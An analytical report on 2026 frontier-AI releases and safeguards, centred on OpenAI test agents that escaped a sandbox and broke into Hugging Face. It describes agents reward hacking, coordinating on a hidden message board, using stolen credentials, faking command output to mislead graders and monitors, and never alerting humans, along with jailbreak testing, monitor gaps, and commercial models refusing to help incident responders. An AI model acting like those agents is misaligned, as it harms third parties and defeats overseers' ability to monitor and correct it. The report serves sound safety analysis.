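On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted the speed of the public release, which came less than three months after Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient in April.

Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and that model is somewhat better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. On a benchmark of complete cyberattacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable public model. Anthropic was relying on new safeguards to prevent the public from using that ability.

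The most important of these are the classifiers that send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. At launch they screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for apparent attempts to distil the model. Users received a notice whenever Opus answered instead. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious, and in biology and chemistry they covered most requests. One reason was that Mythos-class models had outperformed specialist software at predicting how changes to a simple virus would affect its shell. This ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

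Falling back to Opus 4.8 limits the capabilities users can get but doesn't eliminate them. CyberScoop noted that Opus 4.8 has impressive cybersecurity skills of its own, although Anthropic's tests had found it generally much less capable than Mythos Preview.

One safeguard limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models, and at first users got no notice when it took effect. Fortune (2026) reported sharp criticism from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Anthropic soon changed the safeguard so that an Opus model took over, as with the other safeguards. Hidden limits also make outside testing harder, because a tester who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard limited its answer.

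### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released its current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. They too share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests in most applications still go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists can apply for versions with fewer restrictions.

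| Product | Released | Who can use it | Main safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more from June | Biology classifiers; monitoring without blocking in cybersecurity |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Anyone | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Glasswing partners at first | Cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
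| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Anyone | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Applicants whom Anthropic has verified | Fewer restrictions, depending on the applicant's work |

Outside the blocked areas, the two products perform almost identically. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

When Anthropic describes the hacking skills of Mythos 5.2 as restricted, it therefore means that it limits who may use them. The skills are still in the weights that run Fable 5.2, so the guarantee is different from one for a model that lacks them. A model that can't write a sophisticated exploit still can't write one if a classifier fails. Fable's safety depends on safeguards that have to keep working while people try to get around them. Safeguards can also be missing without any attacker, as when Anthropic's bioweapon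 classifiers were off for its contractors.

The classifiers also wouldn't protect against misuse of stolen weights, because they run alongside the model. Someone who copied Fable's weights would have only the model's trained refusals to overcome. The public product's weights therefore need security as strong as the restricted one's.

Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share weights, people can also use one model's behaviour to help predict the other's. In testing, Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and expected the same of Fable 5. That inference is reasonable, and it also applies to harmful behaviour. If Mythos 5 did something harmful unasked while working for a security company, Fable 5 customers would have good reason to ask whether their product might do it too. Anthropic could answer that Fable's safeguards would prevent it, but only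 with evidence that they cover that behaviour. Most of the new classifiers look for misuse by people rather than for a model exceeding its instructions.

Dangerous skills also appear in models that aren't restricted. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6% on the benchmark of complete cyberattacks. Mythos 5.1, a recent model reserved for vetted users, had scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5's ability may be why Fable 5.2 sends suspicious cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

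### How well the safeguards have held

Fable 5's safeguards did very well against straightforward requests at launch. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though nobody was trying to evade them. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known methods of getting past safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none.

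Skilled attackers are a harder test. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none. By the same calculation as for OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, that result is compatible with a true rate of about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of work, and determined attackers could put in that much effort soon after a public launch. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

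The first serious public dispute came within days. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as "a fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

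Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was minor. The company had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and according to Anthropic, the Amazon technique bypassed them only within that margin and did not give access to the model's dangerous abilities. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is a fairly strong argument about the Amazon findings, since other researchers with the report could repeat the comparison, but it does not establish how difficult a more serious bypass would be.

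Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more ordinary coding work. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. By June 30, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

The dispute also showed that there was no common standard for deciding when a bypass is serious enough to withdraw a model. Anthropic proposed judging each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A release decision based on safeguards needs a standard like this, because people will keep finding partial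 failures after launch. The 2026 results for Fable 5 do not automatically apply to Fable 5.2, which has different weights and somewhat different fallbacks.

### Which defenders get the tool

The case for holding Mythos Preview back is that fixing software takes time. If attackers and defenders get a powerful tool on the same day, attackers can use it at once, while defenders still have to find the flaws, write the fixes and persuade people to install them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme as giving defenders "a head start". Its partners maintain software that billions of people depend on, so their fixes can protect many people who never had access to the model. The 10,000 flaws found by June suggest that the partners used the time, even if the extra spending accounts for some of them.

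Restricting access disadvantaged everyone outside the programme. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Glasswing limited the model to a few major technology companies. A hospital or a small software firm had to go on defending itself with weaker tools. Fable 5 helped less than it might have, because its classifiers also block requests to find vulnerabilities, which defenders need to make as much as attackers do. The US government first allowed Mythos 5 back on June 26 for a set of US organisations, and partners abroad had to wait longer.

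How much these defenders lost depends on what was new about the model. If Epoch is right that older models were already good at finding flaws and the clear advance was in exploiting them, the restriction mostly withheld the skill that is more useful to attackers, which is a point in its favour. But writing an exploit is also a good way to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, and Mythos Preview seems to have raised fewer false alarms for this reason. Volunteers who maintain projects in the evenings may therefore have had the most to gain from access, because they can't pay people to check hundreds of doubtful reports as a large company can.

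The head start was also temporary. A model seven months ahead of the trend in April would be about level with it by November, though Epoch's interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027. Restricting access made most sense in the first weeks, when the partners had the most unfixed flaws and rivals were furthest behind, and widening it made sense after that. An October 6 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced three levels of access that qualifying security professionals can apply for, with existing Glasswing members moving into one of them. Smaller teams can now get access, but they still need Anthropic's approval.

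## The Hugging Face incident: harm from a test of unreleased models

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what outsiders might do with it, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models caused harm while only OpenAI was using them. During an internal test of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to do this. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

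### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must turn into a working attack. To prove the attack works, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The tasks are hard; the best model in the benchmark's original paper, Claude Mythos Preview, had 157 successes, as Willison (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

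OpenAI turned off its cybersecurity classifiers and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to draw out the models' full abilities. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, to contain the danger. But agents sometimes need to install software, so every agent could use a shared internal service that was connected to the internet and downloaded packages for them.

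### Warnings from May to early July

The agents had been misusing the package service for weeks. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and soon agents that were supposed to work alone were using the service as a message board. On May 26, agents used the service to reach the internet. The same day, other agents that were allowed to use the web found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the July intrusion, but it was an early sign that agents would use other people's accounts to finish a task.

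An internal team noticed some of the message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4.

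OpenAI then closed the hole it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had internet access and a new message board. Rebuilding the service could not undo what the prototype had learned, because it had been partly trained while the old board and the internet access were available.

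OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. The June 27 alert is the clearest example. The monitoring worked and the responders correctly identified the source, but they treated the activity as acceptable in a test.

### The intrusion and its discovery

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Between July 11 and 13, agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took more credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under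 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. At that point, the company could not identify the model behind the system and had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

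The safeguards that companies build for release slowed Hugging Face's investigation, although the attacking models ran without them. According to Hugging Face, the commercial models it first asked to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers.

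OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and staff began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, ten days after the intrusion began. By then Hugging Face had discovered the attack, stopped it and made it public.

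### The models involved

The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which could suggest an upcoming product. A week later, the company clarified that it was an internal research prototype, "never intended for public release".

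GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available at the time, also took part, but in the test it ran without its classifiers and with other safeguards reduced. One Sol agent repeated an attack that the prototype had developed and ran code on a different Hugging Face server. Another copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. The weights customers were using were therefore capable of taking part in the incident, at least with safeguards reduced in this way.

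METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour, estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack used the prototype and about 5% used Sol. Comparing how likely the two models were to join would also require knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched and how long they ran, but OpenAI has not published enough of this information.

A third model appeared on July 19 and used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service. This was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. The model was another internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. It came from the same family as Astra, the company's next product, but had different post-training.

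### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames much of the behaviour on reward hacking. Reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to a high score more likely, so if an agent cheats and the grader checks only the final answer, training strengthens the cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI also reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as the run went on.

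The prototype's persistence made this worse. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they could reason about a task, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. Customers want persistence from an agent that works for hours on a difficult problem, but in this test OpenAI asked for it on tasks that may have had no legitimate solution.

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

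> (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to the board, though some of the unsolved tasks may have been possible. According to METR, the benchmark's designers estimated that an even larger share of tasks, around 30 to 40%, were impossible. The two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI's version of the grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so some tasks counted as solved may also have had no intended solution.

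The grader's leniency also made the attack on Hugging Face unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the new board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which was all they needed to cheat successfully. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

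OpenAI also explains how the agents influenced each other. It had trained models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks some generalised this to unofficial channels. On the board, agents often accepted goals from others without much suspicion. One held back from running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part at all. These explanations fit the records, but they come from a review after the event. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one cause, such as the impossible tasks, and measures how much the behaviour decreases.

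### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done and why. The three investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August and questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. They published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report.

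METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and on a copy of the main message board. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in the test, about 1,200 had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

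The agents organised themselves by dividing up the work, developing rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions and, near the end, using cryptographic signatures to prove who had sent a message. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents that were running out of time risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This coordination let the group run experiments that no agent could have run alone.

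Many agents recognised that they were outside the scope of their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reviewers' automated search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Agents that recognised the problem had no obvious channel for reporting it.

The inquiry would have missed a good deal if it had kept to its original plan of two days on site. After the second visit, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, which brought coverage of the board to a little over 90%. The reviewers discovered only then that agents had faked parts of their transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra data, but the episode suggests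 that a short investigation that relies on evidence chosen by the company can miss important behaviour even when the company cooperates.

The review had other limits. OpenAI restricted it to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence dates from July 7 or later. The reviewers were not asked to examine the warnings in May, how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the later attack on its own systems. They also did not investigate whether the prototype had contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They could not run the prototype because OpenAI had locked down access to it.

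The biggest weakness of the review may be that the reviewers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The model made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. The reviewers did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. Counts, such as the number of messages, are fairly reliable because they depend on simple searches, but the findings about motives and deception deserve more caution.

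### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI said on July 21 that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and its August report still emphasised finding answers online. METR concluded that most agents were looking for information about how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, this was the main aim of around 60%, while around 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many had both aims, and the reviewers did not have time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI also acknowledged in August that beliefs about the grader kept the agents going, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

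If the agents were only looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of their reason to break out, but an agent trying to fool the grader would still have a reason to do so.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. METR found that agents in about 7% of the transcripts had faked the output of some commands, so the record did not match what the computer had done. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Perhaps those logs accurately recorded the output the agent received, even when that output was false. A monitor reading them could still have been misled about what the agent had done. Neither report settles this, and the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs.

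According to both accounts, the agents were mostly trying to deceive automated graders and showed little sign of planning to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but the same techniques could deceive a company that relies on automated monitoring.

### A test can do harm before any release decision

OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, so there was no release for a gate to block. GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed its release gate as a product with its normal safeguards, but the test ran it without them.

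The conditions that made this test informative also made it dangerous, especially with thousands of copies running at once. Evaluators depend more on the sandbox when they elicit a model's capabilities more thoroughly. They should therefore assess the test's risks before starting it and allow for the model being more capable than they expect, since the test is meant to measure its capabilities.

Rules that apply only before large-scale internal use, like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for models skilled at hacking, could miss this kind of risk. Only a few employees used the prototype, yet they could launch enough agents to overwhelm an internal service. The number of copies, their permissions and how long they run would probably indicate the danger better than the number of employees using the model.

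A test can also turn off some safeguards and keep others. A classifier that blocks an answer changes the result, so OpenAI had a good reason to remove it. A monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and actions usually doesn't affect the result, but OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests either. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

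The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, it described a separate escape, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The company said it had paused a pre-release model that had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI later paused some of its training, and its new monitoring requirement covers both training and tests like this one. It is also using more graders that reward an agent for recognising an impossible task and stopping. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert of June 27 had fallen under that rule, the responders would have had to stop the run, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

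## OpenAI's statements that its products were not affected

Between July 21 and September 1, 2026, OpenAI published several assurances about what the Hugging Face incident meant for its products. A company that calls its products "unaffected" by something an unreleased model did could mean at least four things:

- No customer lost data or service.
- The model responsible is not a product.
- The product's safeguards would have stopped the behaviour.
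- The product's weights lack the tendency that led to it.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, customers' data can be safe from an attack even though the attacking agents ran on the same weights the customers use. OpenAI made claims about its customers, its models and its safeguards. It did not claim that its products' weights lacked the tendency, though readers of its other assurances might well assume this.

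| Date (2026) | OpenAI's statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" drove the incident, with safeguards reduced for the test | Models |
| July 28 | No model "planned for upcoming release" took part in exploiting Hugging Face | Models |
| August 26 | No effect on customer data or on the working and availability of products | Customers |
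| August 26 | Production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour | Safeguards |
| September 1 | Production safeguards "would have prevented" the incident, and Astra was not involved | Safeguards and models |

### Customer data and services

The assurance about customers is the easiest to check in principle, because it concerns past events that should have left records. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and no published evidence seems to contradict the assurance.

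On July 19 the agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that these included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Agents also created network connections that may have exposed a small part of the internal test infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI has named some of the systems involved, but it has not published a full account of what the secrets could open or how it ruled out their use against customer systems. METR and Redwood Research couldn't check this because the attack on OpenAI's own systems was outside the scope of their review.

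The assurance also covers only OpenAI's customers, but the incident could affect people who had never bought anything from OpenAI. Hugging Face lost private data, and agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. In its July 28 update, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and had entered a few more accounts during other tests.

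### From "pre-release model" to research prototype

OpenAI's first description of the main model as "pre-release" implied that customers would soon be using the model that had broken into Hugging Face.

The July 28 correction described the model as a research prototype and stated that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Willison (2026), discussing a timeline from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, quoted the phrase "experimental, unreleased model". By August 26, OpenAI was calling the model an "internal-only research model".

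The simplest explanation is that OpenAI used a loose term in a hurried first statement, which it had labelled preliminary. There is no public evidence that its plans for the model changed. But outsiders can't easily check what a company intended for a model, and they could learn little about the weights from knowing it.

In its July 28 statement, OpenAI ruled out only models "planned for upcoming release", which did not include GPT-5.6 Sol because Sol was already on sale. Fortune (2026) reported the update as meaning that none of the models that exploited Hugging Face were intended for public release, although the same article mentioned that Sol had come out that month. Many customers probably drew the same conclusion, since a reporter covering the incident did.

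The statement also covered only models that had exploited Hugging Face, not the relative of Astra that attacked OpenAI's package service on July 19. OpenAI disclosed on August 26 that this model was related to Astra and stressed that the two had different post-training.

That distinction is reasonable, but customers can't tell from it which of the two models behaves better. OpenAI has not explained how the training differed or how much the models share. Good evidence about Astra has to come from tests of Astra itself, and OpenAI published such tests in September. The related model may have needed less initiative than the original attack required, because earlier agents had left the key material where any agent could read it. It still used that material to create an administrator credential it had no permission to have.

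A prototype can also influence products indirectly. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype and its "derivative models", presumably models built from it or trained on its outputs. OpenAI has not explained what these were for. METR disclosed that OpenAI had removed some details about the prototype's training and use from the reviewers' report to protect intellectual property. Those details might have shown whether the prototype was connected to any product. A connection would matter because experiments have found that one model's tendencies can sometimes pass to another through training data.

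### The tests OpenAI ran afterwards

OpenAI tested whether the safeguards on its products would have caught the agents, and published three main results on August 26.

The first statement was about the classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work. OpenAI found that they would have flagged the high-risk outputs from ExploitGym. METR did not test this, but thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

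OpenAI also tested "auto-review", a mode in its coding product, Codex. When an agent tries to take an action that needs extra permission, a second model reviews the action first and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of agents that had taken part in the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

For the last result, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with the harness and standing instructions of a product. The product's setup could reduce the rate of such attempts more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributes this result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ran one experiment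 or two.

OpenAI calls the auto-review and harness results preliminary. It did not publish the number of runs, the model used in the harness test, or the rate of attempts before and after the change. It says the tendency "can drop" by this much, which may describe the best result rather than a typical one. METR and Redwood had no agreement with OpenAI to assess its safeguards, so the findings are OpenAI's own.

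OpenAI's claim became stronger within a week. In August it wrote that the safeguards would have flagged or detected the behaviour. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, said OpenAI believed they would have prevented the incident. It cited retrospective testing but described no new test of those safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* repeated the assurance and noted that the safeguards had been off as part of the testing procedure.

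Detecting suspicious activity doesn't always stop it. OpenAI's security tool detected some on June 27, but the run continued for another week. A product classifier that automatically blocks a request comes much closer to prevention, as does auto-review if the customer has it switched on and the user doesn't approve a dangerous action when asked.

Testing a reviewer on old records also cannot show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal, because the reviewer was not checking their actions at the time. Many might have stopped at the first refusal, preventing the later steps of the attack, while others might have tried to get around it. OpenAI has a separate test that begins just after auto-review has refused an action. A model fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a poor configuration to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect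 such restrictions, which implies that Sol did not always do so.

OpenAI's claim about prevention is most convincing in the case of a customer who tries to run ExploitGym. The product's classifiers would probably have blocked the hacking tasks before an agent had a reason to look for Hugging Face credentials. This is weaker evidence that the product would stop an agent from breaking into something while working on a harmless request.

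### What a hundredfold reduction leaves

An invented example shows how to read the harness result. Suppose that a model with generic instructions tries to compromise an outside system in 50% of tasks, and that a product's harness and instructions cut this rate a hundredfold:

> 50% ÷ 100 = 0.5%, or five attempts in 1,000 comparable tasks

This is a small risk for a company that runs ten such tasks a year, but across a million tasks it would mean about 5,000 attempts. If the original rate were 0.01%, the same hundredfold reduction would leave one attempt in a million tasks. Customers therefore need to know the original or remaining rate as well as the size of the reduction.

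Showing that a rate is low also takes a lot of testing. A tester would need about 600 runs with no attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.5%, by the calculation used earlier for OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. Many of the ExploitGym agents used millions of tokens each, so 600 comparable runs would be expensive.

An attempt still has to get past any other safeguards. If auto-review missed one attempt in ten, to continue the invented example, an attempt would get through in only one task in 2,000. But that assumes the reviewer is as good at catching the remaining attempts as any others. The attempts that still happen despite good instructions may be those the agent has wrongly concluded are authorised, and the reviewing model might accept the agent's explanation.

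### How ordinary use differs from the test

Agents probably attempt break-ins much more often on ExploitGym's hardest tasks than in ordinary use. Few customers ask an agent to attack software, and most of their tasks have a legitimate solution. Their agents don't usually work beside hundreds of others that are stuck on the same benchmark and sharing ways to cheat. OpenAI's products also don't allow the longest reasoning that some test agents had.

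In other ways, customers take more risk. They often give agents passwords, email accounts and access to live systems, so an agent can do damage without first escaping from a sandbox. Ordinary work also includes tasks that can't be done as instructed, because a file is missing or a link no longer works.

OpenAI saw agents overstep on tasks like these during training. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to get online by exploiting the package service. Another agent had to get a post on a practice social media site to show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time that way. It received a reward for doing so.

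A classifier that screens for hacking requests would probably not have stopped either task. It would have had to detect what the agent did later. These agents were still in training and may have behaved worse than a finished product, but their tasks were much more like a customer's than ExploitGym's are.

Many businesses also use OpenAI's models through its programming interface and write their own instructions and harness. A result for the ChatGPT or Codex harness does not automatically apply to these businesses' agents, which may have better protections or hardly any.

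OpenAI's own experience is another reason not to rely only on tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that staff given limited access to a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added more monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. Customers try a wider range of tasks than staff do, so they may well find other failures.

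### Whether the product's weights have the tendency

To show that a product's weights lack a particular tendency, a company has to test them with the safeguards off, because otherwise the safeguards might account for a good result. The tests should include impossible tasks in ordinary work, exposed credentials, messages from other agents, and runs as long as customers' longest. The company should also test the prototype the same way. If even the prototype behaves well, the tests are probably too easy to reveal the problem.

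The most direct published evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, the product that took part, is the honeypot exercise that OpenAI built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. On September 1, OpenAI reported that the model, running without production safeguards, had targeted the honeypots in 56% of tests.

Sol's weights therefore had the tendency to overstep, at least under these conditions. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not describe normal production use. That is fair, because the tests told the model to develop exploits and used unusually hard tasks, so a customer can't use the figures to estimate how often Sol would overstep while sorting invoices. Most customers would find a comparable figure for everyday tasks that turn out to be impossible more useful, but OpenAI has not published one.

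The incident itself allows a rough comparison between Sol and the prototype. METR received records of 1,196 agents that appeared to have used the main message board, of which 1,074 ran on the prototype and 122 on Sol. About 700 agents joined the attack, and roughly 5% of those, or 35, ran on Sol:

> Sol: 35 ÷ 122 ≈ 29%
>
> Prototype: 665 ÷ 1,074 ≈ 62%

Sol agents that reached the board were therefore perhaps half as likely to join in as the prototype's agents. The figures are rounded, and the agents may have had different tasks and amounts of time. But the comparison suggests that the prototype's training made the behaviour more common but was not its only source. OpenAI also found that, in rare cases, agents had learned to use improvised channels during the training of "some OpenAI models", including the prototype.

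### The case for OpenAI and the main objection

OpenAI's assurances are fairly well supported if they are read narrowly. The prototype was responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI has restricted access to it. Sol took part only with its classifiers off, on tasks that the product would normally refuse. OpenAI considers the combination of causes behind the attack rare. A customer's agent would face several kinds of safeguards, which would have many chances to stop an attack with many steps. By July 28, OpenAI's review had found no other activity by its models on a similar scale. A ChatGPT customer probably had little reason to fear a repeat of this attack.

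Critics of OpenAI's August report object that the company treats suppressing misaligned behavior as if it were fixing the cause. OpenAI lists system prompts, harnesses and auto-review among the measures that "reduce misalignment" in its products. These can make harm less likely, but they leave the model's weights unchanged. The behavior may reappear if a customer uses different instructions or the model stops following its instructions late in a long task.

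The combination of causes may also be less of a coincidence than OpenAI suggests. An agent that keeps trying to complete an impossible task will look for help and may find other agents doing the same. OpenAI trains its models to be persistent and to work together because customers value both. As agents take on longer tasks, the same conditions could become more common.

The objection shows why the success of OpenAI's safeguards would be poor evidence about the weights, and Sol's 56% in the honeypot tests supports that point. The objection doesn't show that the safeguards would have failed. OpenAI could strengthen its case considerably by publishing the full results of its retrospective tests and letting an outside group repeat them.

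### Questions to ask about such a statement

A customer can put these questions to any company that calls its products unaffected:

- Which events does the statement cover? OpenAI's July 28 assurance about upcoming models concerned the break-in at Hugging Face, and left out the later attack on its own systems.
- Did the weights that customers use take part in any form, including with safeguards off?
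- What does the model responsible have in common with the product? If they share a base model or training data, or if one learned from the other's outputs, the company should test the product for the same behaviour.
- Which safeguards would have stopped it, and are they on by default? A business that uses the programming interface should ask which of them apply there.
- How often did the behaviour occur with and without the safeguards, and in how many runs?
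- Did the tests include ordinary tasks that had gone wrong, with the kind of access customers give their agents?
- Did the safeguards face a live agent that could react to them, or only a recording?
- Who outside the company has checked the answer, and what did the company keep from them?
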